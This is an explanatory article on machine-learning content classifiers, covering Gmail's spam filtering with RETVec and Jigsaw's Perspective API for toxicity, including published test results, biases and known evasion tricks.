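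Spammers can also get a message past a filter by padding it with words common in legitimate mail. One spam message got through Graham's filter because it happened to contain "perl", "python", "tcl", "scripting" and "morris", which were common in his mail because he was a programmer with a friend called Morris. Of the fifteen words that gave the strongest evidence either way, twelve indicated legitimate mail and only three ("guarantee", "cgi" and "prices") indicated spam. Google still listed "keyword stuffing" among spammers' methods in 2023.

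Graham's defence against spammers was to give each user a separate filter trained on that user's mail, because a spammer can't know which words a stranger's friends use. A provider that uses one shared model loses some of this protection, since a spammer can open an account there and test messages against the same filter everyone else has.

### Why tokenizers fail on disguised words

A neural classifier has the same weakness if its tokenizer looks up whole words in a fixed list and replaces any word it doesn't find with a single code for "unknown". The classifier then receives the same code for "V1agra" as for a rare surname.

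Subword tokenizers handle unknown words by splitting them into pieces. Gmail's model previously used one of these tokenizers, SentencePiece. A common word may be a single piece, with an embedding that training has linked to spam. A disguised spelling such as "V1agra" might be split into "V", "1", "ag" and "ra", whose embeddings reflect all the other words they occur in. The classifier needs examples to learn that this sequence is suspicious, and another spelling produces a different sequence. If each letter of a six-letter word has three lookalikes, the word has 4⁶ = 4,096 possible spellings.

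Spammers can disguise words in ways readers can't see. Google mentions invisible characters and homoglyphs, which are characters that look alike but have different codes, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". Either can change how a tokenizer splits a word that looks normal.

### How RETVec encodes a word

*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's replacement, the Resilient and Efficient Text Vectorizer. A vectorizer serves as both the tokenizer and the embedding table. RETVec has no vocabulary and builds each word's embedding from its characters.

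1. It reads up to 16 characters of the word. More than 95% of the words in its training data are shorter than that.
2. It replaces each character with its number in Unicode, the standard that covers nearly all writing systems, and writes that number as 24 binary digits. The Latin "a" is 97, or 1100001 with zeros in the remaining places.
3. It joins the digits into one list of 16 × 24 = 384 zeros and ones.
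4. A network with about 230,000 parameters compresses the list to 256 numbers, which the classifier receives as the word's embedding.

For comparison, a table of 32,000 word pieces with 256 numbers each holds about 8 million parameters.

The first three steps do little against disguises by themselves. The Cyrillic "а" is number 1072, and its binary digits have little in common with those of 97, the Latin "a". Deleting one letter moves every later letter to a new place in the list. The network in the fourth step has to learn to treat the disguised and original lists alike.

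Bursztein and colleagues trained it on 88.8 million distinct words from web pages in 157 languages, plus 8.88 million random strings. They made 20 versions of each, 4 unchanged and 16 with typos, or about 1.9 billion in total. A program chose from 22 kinds of alteration, including dropped letters, swapped adjacent letters, letters replaced by those on neighbouring keys, inserted punctuation, emoji and homoglyphs. It made at most four changes to each word and altered no more than a quarter of its characters.

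Each training batch contained two versions of every word in it. The training objective measures how similar two embeddings are on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Apart from a step that skips easy pairs, the penalty for one word is

(1/4) ln(1 + e^(−4(s − 0.5))) + (1/40) ln(1 + Σ e^(40(t − 0.5))),

where s is the similarity between the two versions of the word and the sum runs over its similarities t to the other words in the batch. Raising s from 0.3 to 0.9 cuts the first term from 0.29 to 0.05. A different word adds almost nothing to the second term at a similarity of 0.4, but 0.10 at 0.6. Training therefore pulls the versions of a word together and pushes different words apart until they are no longer close.

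This design has limits. An eight-letter word got at most two changes in training, so a word with a dot between every pair of letters is well outside the network's training data. RETVec also encodes one word at a time, so it can't rejoin a word that a spammer has broken up with spaces. It doesn't counter padding either, because the harmless words that spammers add are spelt correctly.

### RETVec in tests

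Bursztein and colleagues compared RETVec with four other vectorizers by training the same classifiers from scratch and changing only the vectorizer. They used three architectures (a small BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network) and four datasets: AG News, English Yelp reviews, Amazon reviews in six languages, and MASSIVE, a set of short voice-assistant commands in 51 languages. Each result is an average of three runs.

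RETVec had the best overall accuracy, 88.0%, compared with 87.1% for whole words and 85.8% for SentencePiece. Most of its lead over whole words came from MASSIVE, where it scored 73.0% against 70.4%. RETVec and whole words tied on the Amazon reviews, and fastText's word embeddings did slightly better than RETVec on both English datasets. With convolutional networks, whole words did better, averaging 87.6% to RETVec's 85.9%.

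The team tested resilience by adding one typo to each of a growing share of the words in the test texts. They also ran three attack programs on 1,000 news stories, searching for small misspellings that change the classifier's output. The table gives the percentage of AG News stories classified correctly at each share of misspelt words, averaged over the three architectures. The last column gives the attacks' average success rate against the small BERT. BPE is another subword tokenizer.

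| Vectorizer | No typos | 20% of words | 50% of words | All words | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 92.0 | 91.0 | 86.8 | 49.1 | 63.9 |
| SentencePiece | 91.8 | 89.9 | 82.8 | 51.5 | 71.3 |
| BPE | 91.6 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 46.3 | 67.8 |
| fastText | 92.8 | 91.6 | 87.8 | 59.7 | 56.3 |
| RETVec without its network | 91.0 | 89.6 | 85.5 | 68.5 | 45.6 |
| RETVec | 92.6 | 91.6 | 89.9 | 81.2 | 44.8 |

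RETVec's advantage is large only when typos are very common, as they are in some spam but seldom in ordinary writing. According to the paper's summary, RETVec is up to 15% more resilient when 20% of words contain typos. In the detailed results, its average lead at that rate across all four datasets is about 2 points over whole words, 4 over SentencePiece, 5 over BPE and 14 over fastText, which failed on MASSIVE even without typos. The test somewhat favours RETVec, because its network was trained on the same kinds of typo and the other vectorizers were not.

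The attack results are a better guide to how RETVec would perform against an opponent. RETVec cut the attacks' success rate by more than 10 points compared with the next best vectorizer. Nearly all of that reduction came from the character encoding, since the version without the network did almost as well. But the attacks still changed 44.8% of the correct answers. One of the three attack programs, TextBugger, succeeded 67.9% of the time. The weakest succeeded 9.7% of the time, and a vectorizer that used whole words did better against it than RETVec.

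RETVec also performs slightly worse than SentencePiece on general language tasks. A full-sized BERT pretrained with RETVec averaged 79.1 on GLUE, a standard set of such tasks, compared with 79.6 for SentencePiece. RETVec without its network scored 79.4, and the team recommends that version for pretraining large models.

### Google's production figures

In November 2023, Google announced that RETVec had replaced the previous vectorizer in Gmail's spam classifier. The company reported that the change improved the spam detection rate by 38%, reduced the false positive rate by 19.4% and reduced the model's use of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, by 83%. All three figures are relative, and Google didn't publish the baselines.

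The 38% in Google's announcement probably refers to the share of previously missed spam that the new classifier catches, though Google doesn't say so. The RETVec paper reports a test on Google's internal data in which replacing SentencePiece with RETVec raised recall by about 0.51% at a false positive rate of 0.80%, which meant catching 38% of the spam that the old model had missed. If 0.51 points are 38% of the misses, the old model missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one misses about 0.8%, so recall rose from roughly 98.7% to 99.2%. Read literally, as a 38% increase in the detection rate, the announcement's figure would mean that the old classifier caught no more than about 72% of spam, since the new rate can't exceed 100%.

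The effect of the 19.4% reduction depends on how much legitimate mail the classifier flagged before. If it flagged 1%, it now wrongly flags 1,940 fewer messages per million legitimate ones. If it flagged 0.01%, it flags about 19 fewer. The figures also combine several changes, because Google shrank the transformer behind RETVec when it made the switch. In the paper's test, which changed only the vectorizer, the model responded in 30% less time.

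Spam is easier to filter with high precision than hate speech because it is more prevalent. Around 2017, Google estimated that 50–70% of the messages Gmail received were spam, according to ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*. At a prevalence of 50%, a classifier with a recall of 98.7% and a false positive rate of 0.80% has a precision of about 99%. At the 0.29% prevalence that Tonneau and colleagues found for hateful tweets, its precision would be about 26%. However, the text model may receive a lower proportion of spam if checks that need less computation remove much of it first.

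Google said in both 2022 and 2024 that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) repeats the figure for phishing and malware. Because the figure has stayed the same, it doesn't show whether the filter is improving. It also depends on how Google counts the spam it failed to recognise, which the company doesn't explain. According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, or about 14 billion a day. If those are 99.9% of the total, about 14 million a day get through, which is one message every six months or so for each of Gmail's 2.5 billion users. Many people see more unwanted mail than that, perhaps because they count marketing mail that Google does not.

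A spam filter must be efficient enough to keep up with incoming mail. On 24 January 2026, a brief fault in one part of Gmail's processing led other parts to retry their requests so often that they overloaded the spam checks. Failure rates were high for 4 hours and 53 minutes, according to Google's incident report (2026). Gmail delivered the unscanned messages with a warning, most of them no more than ten minutes late. Engineers added computing capacity and switched off some functions until the system recovered.

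### AI-written spam and AI filters

Spammers can now use language models to reword their emails. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email-security company Barracuda analysed malicious and unsolicited emails from February 2022 to April 2025 for *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). They assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used those emails to measure how often their detectors wrongly classified human writing as AI-generated. They estimated that by April 2025 AI was generating 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise, in which a criminal typically asks a company's finance chief to transfer money. Barracuda's systems had caught these emails, so the figures could differ for emails that got past the filters.

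The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer errors than those written by people, but were no more urgent in tone. Some appeared to be reworded versions of one message. In *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Shein (2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, isn't worried by the trend as long as AI-generated spam remains text-based. But RETVec has nothing to repair in a correctly spelt message with new wording. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Afane and colleagues in which rewording by a language model substantially reduced detection by several filters, including Gmail's.

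*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of mobile scams that people had posted on Reddit, found that over 95% resembled other scams in meaning but not in sentence structure. A filter that represents meaning has a better chance of catching these scams than one that looks for repeated phrases, which would miss most of them.

Google has added its own language models. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, describes one that the company trained on spam, phishing and malware. According to Wen, a senior product director at Google, it blocks 20% more spam and checks about 1,000 times as many user reports each day as before. The 20% has the same problem as the 38%, because a filter that already stops 99.9% of spam can block only slightly more. Wen also reports that users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. This figure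 is more informative because total email traffic had surged, but it counts only the scams that users noticed and reported.

External tests of language models as email filters have had mixed results. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly with no false positives. That sample is too small to judge a filter that handles billions of messages. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate, finding no false positives would be consistent with an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.8%.

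In a larger test, Toth and colleagues took 3,300 real emails, had a language model write six new versions of each, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 2.5 to label all 23,100 as phishing, spam or valid. Gemini was good at finding phishing, with an F1 of 0.939 from the subject and body alone. Its overall accuracy was no lower on the reworded versions, while Qwen's fell. With the sender, links and attachment names added, Gemini's F1 for phishing rose to 0.958, and the number of valid emails it mistook for phishing fell from 398 to 215. The size of this effect is uncertain because a language model had invented many of the links and attachment names.

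Both models were bad at recognising ordinary spam. Gemini found 28.65% of it from the text alone and only 24.74% with the extra details, and it labelled most of the rest valid. Toth and colleagues point out that whether a promotion or a conference invitation is spam depends on what the recipient wants. A model can't get that information from the message, however well it interprets the text.

### Evidence outside the text

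*Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) lists user reports among the main signals Gmail uses, along with the sender's IP address, the domain and whether a bulk sender has authenticated its mail. The filters learn from users who mark a message as spam or signal that they want a sender's mail in their inbox. The supervising model that Google introduced in late 2024 weighs hundreds of signals whenever Gmail flags a risky message. Google has not published how much of the filtering depends on a message's text and how much on other signals.

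Authentication lets a receiving server check that a message comes from the domain it names. Under one common standard, the Sender Policy Framework, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, and a message from any other server fails the check. This stops a spammer from using a bank's domain, but the spammer can still register a similar-looking domain and authenticate that. Providers therefore also track each domain's reputation, based on its past mail and the complaints about it.

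These signals are harder to fake than wording. A language model can rewrite a message many times for almost nothing, but a new domain costs money and has no history of wanted mail. Graham made a similar argument in 2002, when he guessed that spammers would find it harder to make their headers look legitimate than their messages. He also predicted that once filters forced spammers to drop the sales pitch, spam would consist of a short, neutral greeting and a link.

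Scammers now replace their links on a large scale, as a 2026 case shows. Google sued a group called the Outsider Enterprise in connection with 2.5 million scam texts sent to Android phones in two weeks, according to Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026). Google linked the group to more than a million fraudulent web addresses and 9,000 fake websites, so a blocklist of exact addresses would need over a hundred entries per site on average. Google worked with three American phone companies to block the texts. It also alleges in its complaint that members encouraged each other to write the websites' code with Gemini.

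Gmail blocks more than 100 million phishing attempts a day. In an October 2026 interview with Ramírez, *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (2026), Laurie Richardson, Google's head of trust and safety, described fighting such abuse as "a game of volume". Her teams look for signs of the same culprits across several Google products.

Small, personalized attacks leave fewer such signs. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, researchers collected public information about 7,700 participants and had a language model write a personalized email to each one. These emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing emails, whether a person or a model had written the generic version. An attacker who sends a few such emails from a hijacked account with valid authentication and a years-long history of normal mail avoids most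 of the signals that filters use to detect bulk spam.

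## Harassment: Perspective API, 2017 to 2026

Perspective API has been the standard classifier for abusive comments for most of the past decade. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 as a free web service. A site sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", along with scores for narrower attributes such as "threat", "insult" and "identity attack". It uses only the text of a comment, whereas Gmail's filter can also check who sent a message and where its links lead. Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026.

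### Wikipedia's personal attacks and the definition of toxicity

According to Rieder and Skop's *The fabrics of machine moderation* (2021), the project grew out of a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women who had been targets of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. Jigsaw concluded that abuse drives people out of discussions and that most sites can't pay staff to read every comment.

The first data came from Wikipedia. For *Ex Machina* (2016), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, of Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation, collected 63 million comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. Crowd workers labeled 115,737 of them, with at least ten people judging each comment. Only 0.9% of a random sample were personal attacks, so the team added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five from around the time of each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks.

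The workers often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, and the team used that disagreement in training. If seven of ten workers called a comment an attack, the usual training label would be "attack", but the team also trained models on the share, 0.7. Those models were slightly better even at predicting the majority label. The best one was a small neural network that counted short runs of characters instead of words, which probably helped with misspelt insults. Its AUC was 96.6%, meaning that it scored a random attack above a random harmless comment 96.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Unlike precision, AUC doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

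Perspective's main attribute, toxicity, is broader than personal attacks. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive people out of the conversation. Crowd workers rated comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". Their instructions, which Rieder and Skop quote, also covered comments "otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave. A rude remark unlikely to drive anyone away is therefore toxic under the instructions but not under the public definition.

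*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) criticises this mismatch and also doubts the premise that toxic comments make people leave. It cites an experiment in which hiding toxic posts from people's feeds reduced their time on social media. The premise may still hold for the people under attack, since a post can drive its target away while it keeps other people reading, and a single score can't represent both effects.

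Hartmann and colleagues also point out that the scores don't measure how many annotators would agree, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that seven in ten readers would find a comment toxic. Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a set of comments, half of which were toxic, so the scores are too high for sites where toxic comments are rare.

### Publishers, game platforms and AI companies

The New York Times, an early partner, gave Jigsaw 16 million comments, dating back to 2007, that Times moderators had reviewed. Jigsaw used them to build a second set of attributes, including one that predicts whether a Times moderator would reject a comment. Other news sites then used that attribute too, which meant applying the Times's standards for discussion to their own comments.

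In February 2021, Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day, or almost 5,800 a second. The announcement describes several uses:

- The New York Times approved the comments most likely to pass and sorted the others for its moderators. It was able to open about a third more articles to comments.
- Coral, a commenting system used by many newspapers, warned people before they posted something that scored as toxic. In a controlled study with the newspaper group McClatchy, 40% of users changed their comment.
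- FACEIT, a gaming platform, used the scores to issue warnings and bans, which players could appeal to a human moderator. It reported 20% fewer toxic messages.
- Cofina, a Portuguese publisher, cut human moderation by 60%, saving at least two hours a day.

These are customers' results from a press release, and only the McClatchy figure comes from a controlled study. Editing a comment doesn't necessarily make it kinder. At OpenWeb, another commenting company, 44.7% of the users who edited their comments removed or replaced offensive words, and 7.6% rewrote the whole comment. The rest made other changes, which may have included disguising the offensive word.

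Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation because its models would always make some mistakes. Coral's warnings and the New York Times's sorting fit that advice better than FACEIT's bans, which a person reviewed only after an appeal.

Many requests to Perspective were not for moderating comments. Around 2021, Jigsaw's engineers noticed spikes in traffic, according to OODA Loop. AI companies had begun to use the service on text fed to and produced by language models. Slashdot, summarising a Fast Company report, lists OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among those that used Perspective to evaluate their models and make them less toxic. Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw said the company had to be "a little bit careful" about this use because it had built Perspective for conversations between people.

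### The byte-level rebuild

Perspective's earlier models gave each word an embedding, and Jigsaw trained a separate model for each language. This design worked poorly on disguised words and comments that mix two languages. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the replacement, which uses an architecture called Charformer. Charformer reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store it, and learns during training how to group them, so it needs no fixed vocabulary.

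1. The model gives each byte an embedding, and a small convolution mixes in information from the bytes next to it.
2. It divides the text into blocks of one byte, then separately into blocks of two, three and four, and combines the embeddings in each block into one. Every byte now belongs to four blocks, one of each size.
3. A learned function gives each block a score p.
4. At each byte, the model converts the four scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight for block size b is e^(p_b) / (e^(p₁) + e^(p₂) + e^(p₃) + e^(p₄)).
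5. The byte's new embedding is the weighted sum of the embeddings of its four blocks.
6. The model averages neighbouring positions in pairs, which halves the length of the text, and passes the result to an ordinary transformer.

Suppose the four blocks around a byte score 0, 1, 0 and 2. Their weights are about 8%, 22%, 8% and 61%, so the model represents the byte mainly as part of a four-byte block. Charformer's weights change smoothly with the scores, so training adjusts them along with the rest of the model, whereas an ordinary tokenizer splits a word in a single way that training the classifier can't change.

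Replacing the "i" in an insult with "1" changes one byte and leaves the blocks further along the word the same, whereas a subword tokenizer might split the whole word differently. Unlike RETVec in Gmail, the model also reads across the spaces between words. For mixed languages, the main advantage is that the 256 possible byte values cover every writing system, so the service doesn't have to identify a comment's language before choosing a model.

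Jigsaw pretrained the model on equal parts of multilingual web text and a private collection of 4.6 billion comments and messages, including some that sites had sent to Perspective for scoring. During pretraining, the model had to fill in hidden stretches of text averaging 20 bytes. Jigsaw then fine-tuned the model on 38 million labelled records, mostly in English.

The main comparison model in the tests was a multilingual BERT that Jigsaw had pretrained on the same comments, with a vocabulary of 200,000 word pieces made for those comments. The table gives AUC as a percentage. The first four rows use comments from Perspective's traffic, which Jigsaw translated into several languages and had people label.

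| Test | Earlier Perspective | Multilingual BERT (235M weights) | Byte-level model (102M) | Byte-level model (268M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.4 | 98.2 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| Japanese | – | 64.9 | 86.7 | 89.6 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | – | 83.2 | 95.4 | 96.8 |
| Average of 12 languages | – | 84.0 | 91.0 | 91.9 |
| Mixed-language comments, Perspective traffic | 71.6 | 81.1 | 87.6 | 90.2 |
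| Mixed-language comments, public competition | 75.2 | 92.4 | 91.9 | 94.5 |

BERT did slightly better in English, putting 1.8% of pairs in the wrong order compared with 2.3% for the byte-level models. That difference is noticeable for a service with mostly English traffic. In most other languages, BERT did much worse than they did. Reading bytes doesn't explain all of that gap, because mT5, a Google model that uses word pieces, averaged 90.6 with 278 million weights. The clearer benefit of reading bytes is size, since the smaller byte-level model did as well as mT5 with little more than a third of the weights.

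For the obfuscation test, Lees and colleagues took English comments from news sites and replaced each letter, with a set probability, with a lookalike. An "a" could become "4" or "@", and a vowel could disappear. With no replacements, the models performed about equally. At every rate from 10% to 50%, the smaller byte-level model beat the earlier Perspective, BERT and a small mT5, although all of them got worse. After extra training on comments with 30% of the letters replaced, the byte-level model returned to its original AUC of 86.0, while mT5 remained 2.1 points below its original score. The replacements were random, so the test doesn't measure how the model would do against a person who keeps trying spellings until one gets through.

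Hostility without hostile words was much harder to detect. On a test of microaggressions and other veiled insults, the larger byte-level model had an AUC of only 60.7% even after training for that task, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Jigsaw put the larger model into service on 9 December 2021 for ten languages that Perspective hadn't covered. Earlier candidates had been too inaccurate, too biased or too slow. Reading text as bytes produces longer sequences, which slow a transformer down, but grouping the bytes and removing a part of the network used only in pretraining raised training speed from 18.3 to 32.9 steps a second. The model typically answered in about 200 milliseconds. The engineers also found one model easier to maintain than many, and they no longer had to keep each model matched to the right vocabulary.

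At that point the new model handled about 15 requests a second, or 1.3 million a day, compared with the 500 million a day that Jigsaw had reported for the whole service ten months earlier. English and the other established languages stayed on the older models at launch, and Jigsaw planned to move them later.

### Identity terms, negation and quoted abuse

Perspective's best-known failure, which appeared in its first year, was giving high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) explains that most of the training comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender were toxic. The labels were mostly right, but the model learned to treat those words as signs of abuse.

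Jigsaw disclosed the problem and worked on it openly. Its researchers put 51 identity terms into template sentences, some toxic and some harmless, to measure how much each term raised the score. They then added Wikipedia articles containing those terms to the training data as harmless examples, until each term was no more likely to appear in a toxic text than any other word. Jigsaw also ran a public competition to reduce this kind of bias, using about two million comments from the Civil Comments platform. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* found great improvement by 2020.

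This method can only fix the terms on the list, and Rieder and Skop point out that the list included no terms for social class. The byte-level model had similar gaps. When Lees and colleagues tested it with templates in 12 languages, most results were acceptable, but harmless Korean and Japanese sentences containing the word for "homosexual" tended to score at least as high as toxic sentences without it. They acknowledged that the model needed more work on bias.

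In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) instead tested classifiers on one ability at a time. They designed 29 tests, with 3,728 short texts, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Many harmless texts differ only slightly from hateful ones, as "I love immigrants" does from "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked each text, and the team discarded any on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

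In December 2020, the team ran Perspective's "identity attack" attribute on these texts with a threshold of 0.5. It classified 89.5% of the hateful texts correctly but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. The table compares its percentage of correct answers with those of two BERT models the team had fine-tuned on well-known academic datasets.

| Type of text | Correct label | Perspective | Two BERT models |
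|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | hateful | 100.0 | 75.9 and 87.2 |
| Hate with spaces inside words | hateful | 74.0 | 37.6 and 43.9 |
| Hate with digits for letters | hateful | 68.2 | 43.9 and 48.0 |
| Harmless swearing | not hateful | 98.0 | 99.0 and 100.0 |
| Neutral statements about a group | not hateful | 84.1 | 20.6 and 58.7 |
| Positive statements about a group | not hateful | 54.0 | 21.7 and 52.9 |
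| Slurs reclaimed by the group | not hateful | 28.4 | 33.3 and 39.5 |
| Replies that quote hate to condemn it | not hateful | 15.6 | 26.6 and 32.9 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | not hateful | 3.8 | 12.0 and 12.8 |

Jigsaw's work on identity terms had evidently helped with neutral statements, where Perspective was far more accurate than the academic models. It was also the most accurate model overall, at 76.6%, though flagging every text would have scored 68.8%, the share that are hateful. It did worst on texts in which a few words reverse the meaning of a hateful phrase. A site that used these scores to remove comments would have deleted many from people who were objecting to abuse.

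The threshold may account for some of these errors, since Jigsaw recommended a higher one, 0.7, for toxicity scores. HateCheck also does not measure how often such texts occur on a real site.

Two months after the test, Jigsaw promised to keep retraining its models and reducing bias. Its engineers also said that Perspective had become better at detecting hate speech and toxicity, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*. But detection was already Perspective's strength on HateCheck, and false alarms were the bigger problem. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) tested the rebuilt Perspective on a new set of difficult texts and again found serious weaknesses in several categories.

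### German, dialects and missing context

In *Toxic Bias* (2024), Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found that Perspective gave German text much higher toxicity scores than text in other languages. In a sample of 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries, the median score was 0.075 for tweets from German-speaking countries and 0.023 for the rest. To test whether Germans were simply ruder on Twitter, the researchers translated German tweets about Covid vaccines into English. The median fell from 0.132 to 0.012. Italian tweets scored almost the same before and after translation, so the drop probably wasn't due to translation software softening insults. When the researchers translated Italian tweets into both German and English, they got similar results.

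The study then simulated a site that removes every tweet scoring above a threshold. Scoring the German originals instead of their English translations increased removals by a median of about 430% across all thresholds. At a threshold of 0.7, the site would remove about ten times more tweets.

Something in the German model was probably broken. A handful of scores, identical to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of the German results, and the researchers could find no words or characters that explained them. Encyclopedia summaries had the same pattern. A site that noticed the bias could have partly offset it with a higher threshold for German, but a fixed correction wouldn't have worked well because the gap grew as scores rose.

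Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective flags African-American English too often, as academic classifiers do. They also cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw hasn't published who labelled its comments, so outsiders can't tell whether the dialect problem comes from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments.

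Perspective also scores each comment alone, just as the crowd workers had judged them. Wulczyn and colleagues left out the conversation and the author's history so that anyone could test the models by typing in examples, and so that sites other than Wikipedia could use them. As a result, an insult between friends gets the same score as the same insult from a stranger.

Perspective performs worse when people use it to measure something other than toxicity, such as political incivility, which can be expressed in polite language. In a study of tweets by members of the US Congress, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33 against human coders' judgments of political incivility.

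### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw kept its promise to retrain Perspective, but retraining changed the scores it gave to the same text. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) showed this in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, using RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings. Researchers have language models continue these openings and then use Perspective to check whether the results are toxic. The published scores for the openings dated from before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023, the number above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They describe this as a 49% reduction, although the two counts give 46%.

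About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. Many of the changes were clear improvements. The toxicity score of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and that of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores for several openings with unusual compound swear words rose from below 0.25 to above 0.6.

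Even when updates improved Perspective's scores, they made it harder to compare results over time. HELM, a public comparison of language models run at Stanford University, scored each model's text when the model joined and didn't score it again. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the text of all 37 models, about six months after HELM began, the results changed for 13 of them. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd on the same text. In research on making language models less toxic, a new method could appear better than an old one just because researchers had scored it with a later version of Perspective.

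Jigsaw announced changes on a mailing list but told users that it couldn't announce every update and that scores might change without warning. It also offered no way to keep using an older version. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to record the date of every score and to rescore old text before comparing it with new text.

Updates to Perspective caused the same problem for sites. If an update lowers most scores, a site with a fixed threshold removes fewer comments even though its users behave as before. A site that uses Perspective to measure its progress may then conclude that its users have become more polite.

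### HateDay: a random day on Twitter

Test sets like HateCheck contain far more hate than a real platform. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues instead randomly sampled all 375 million tweets posted in one 24-hour period in September 2022. They took 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and another 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and all three agreed on 93.4% of them.

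An average of 0.7% were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. The lower average of 0.29% in the group's later study covers only the eight languages, not the country samples.

The researchers measured performance by average precision, which averages a classifier's precision over all levels of recall. The models they tested averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic hate speech datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Perspective scored 95.1%, 58.9% and 10.1% respectively in English.

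Part of this drop comes from the lower prevalence of hate in HateDay. A classifier that ranks texts at random has an average precision equal to the prevalence of hate, which is about 69% on HateCheck and 0.4% for English tweets on HateDay. Perspective's 95.1% on HateCheck is less than one and a half times the chance level, while its 10.1% on HateDay is about 25 times the chance level. The drop therefore doesn't mean that Perspective lost most of its ability to tell hate from other text.

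As in the later study, many false alarms were tweets that were offensive but not hateful. These made up almost a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in the average sample. Other false alarms were tweets that quoted hate to criticise it, a type of text that Perspective also got wrong on HateCheck. Attacks on political groups were common on Twitter but rare in academic datasets, and models did better where the targets in the datasets matched those on Twitter. The amount of labelled data for a language was not significantly related to performance.

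Perspective still did better than most of the alternatives. The table gives the average precision on HateDay of Perspective's "identity attack" attribute, the best open-source classifier in each language, and Llama 3.1, a language model prompted to detect hate.

| Language | Perspective | Best open-source classifier | Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 10.2 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
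| English | 10.1 | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| French | 37.7 | 16.0 | 7.3 |
| German | 18.8 | 19.3 | 5.8 |
| Indonesian | 11.1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Portuguese | 14.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Spanish | 34.1 | 11.6 | 7.2 |
| Turkish | 6.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

Perspective led in every language except German, including Turkish, which it didn't officially support. Earlier comparisons on academic datasets had found academic classifiers ahead. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Jigsaw designed Perspective to work on unfamiliar text, while academic models suit the datasets that researchers use to train and test them. In Nigeria, an open-source classifier scored 30.9% to Perspective's 8.6%. HateDay's labelling rules were partly based on the classifier's, which probably helped it.

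The samples contain few hateful tweets, from 31 in Kenya to 430 in India, so small differences such as the one in German mean little. Llama 3.1 was a small model even in 2024, so its results are weak evidence of what current language models can do.

None of the classifiers was good enough to remove tweets without human review. Even with the best classifier for each language or country, moderators would have had to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. In English, that was 5.1 million tweets a day. If moderators had read only the top-scoring 1%, they would have caught just 20–40% of the hateful tweets in most samples.

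### What depended on Perspective

When many sites use one classifier, they share its mistakes. A harmless phrase that scores 0.9 in one newspaper's comment section scores 0.9 in every other comment section that uses the classifier. Nogara and colleagues cite research showing that well-known antisemitic code words can greatly reduce a message's toxicity score. Anyone who finds such a trick on one site can use it on every other site that relies on the same attribute.

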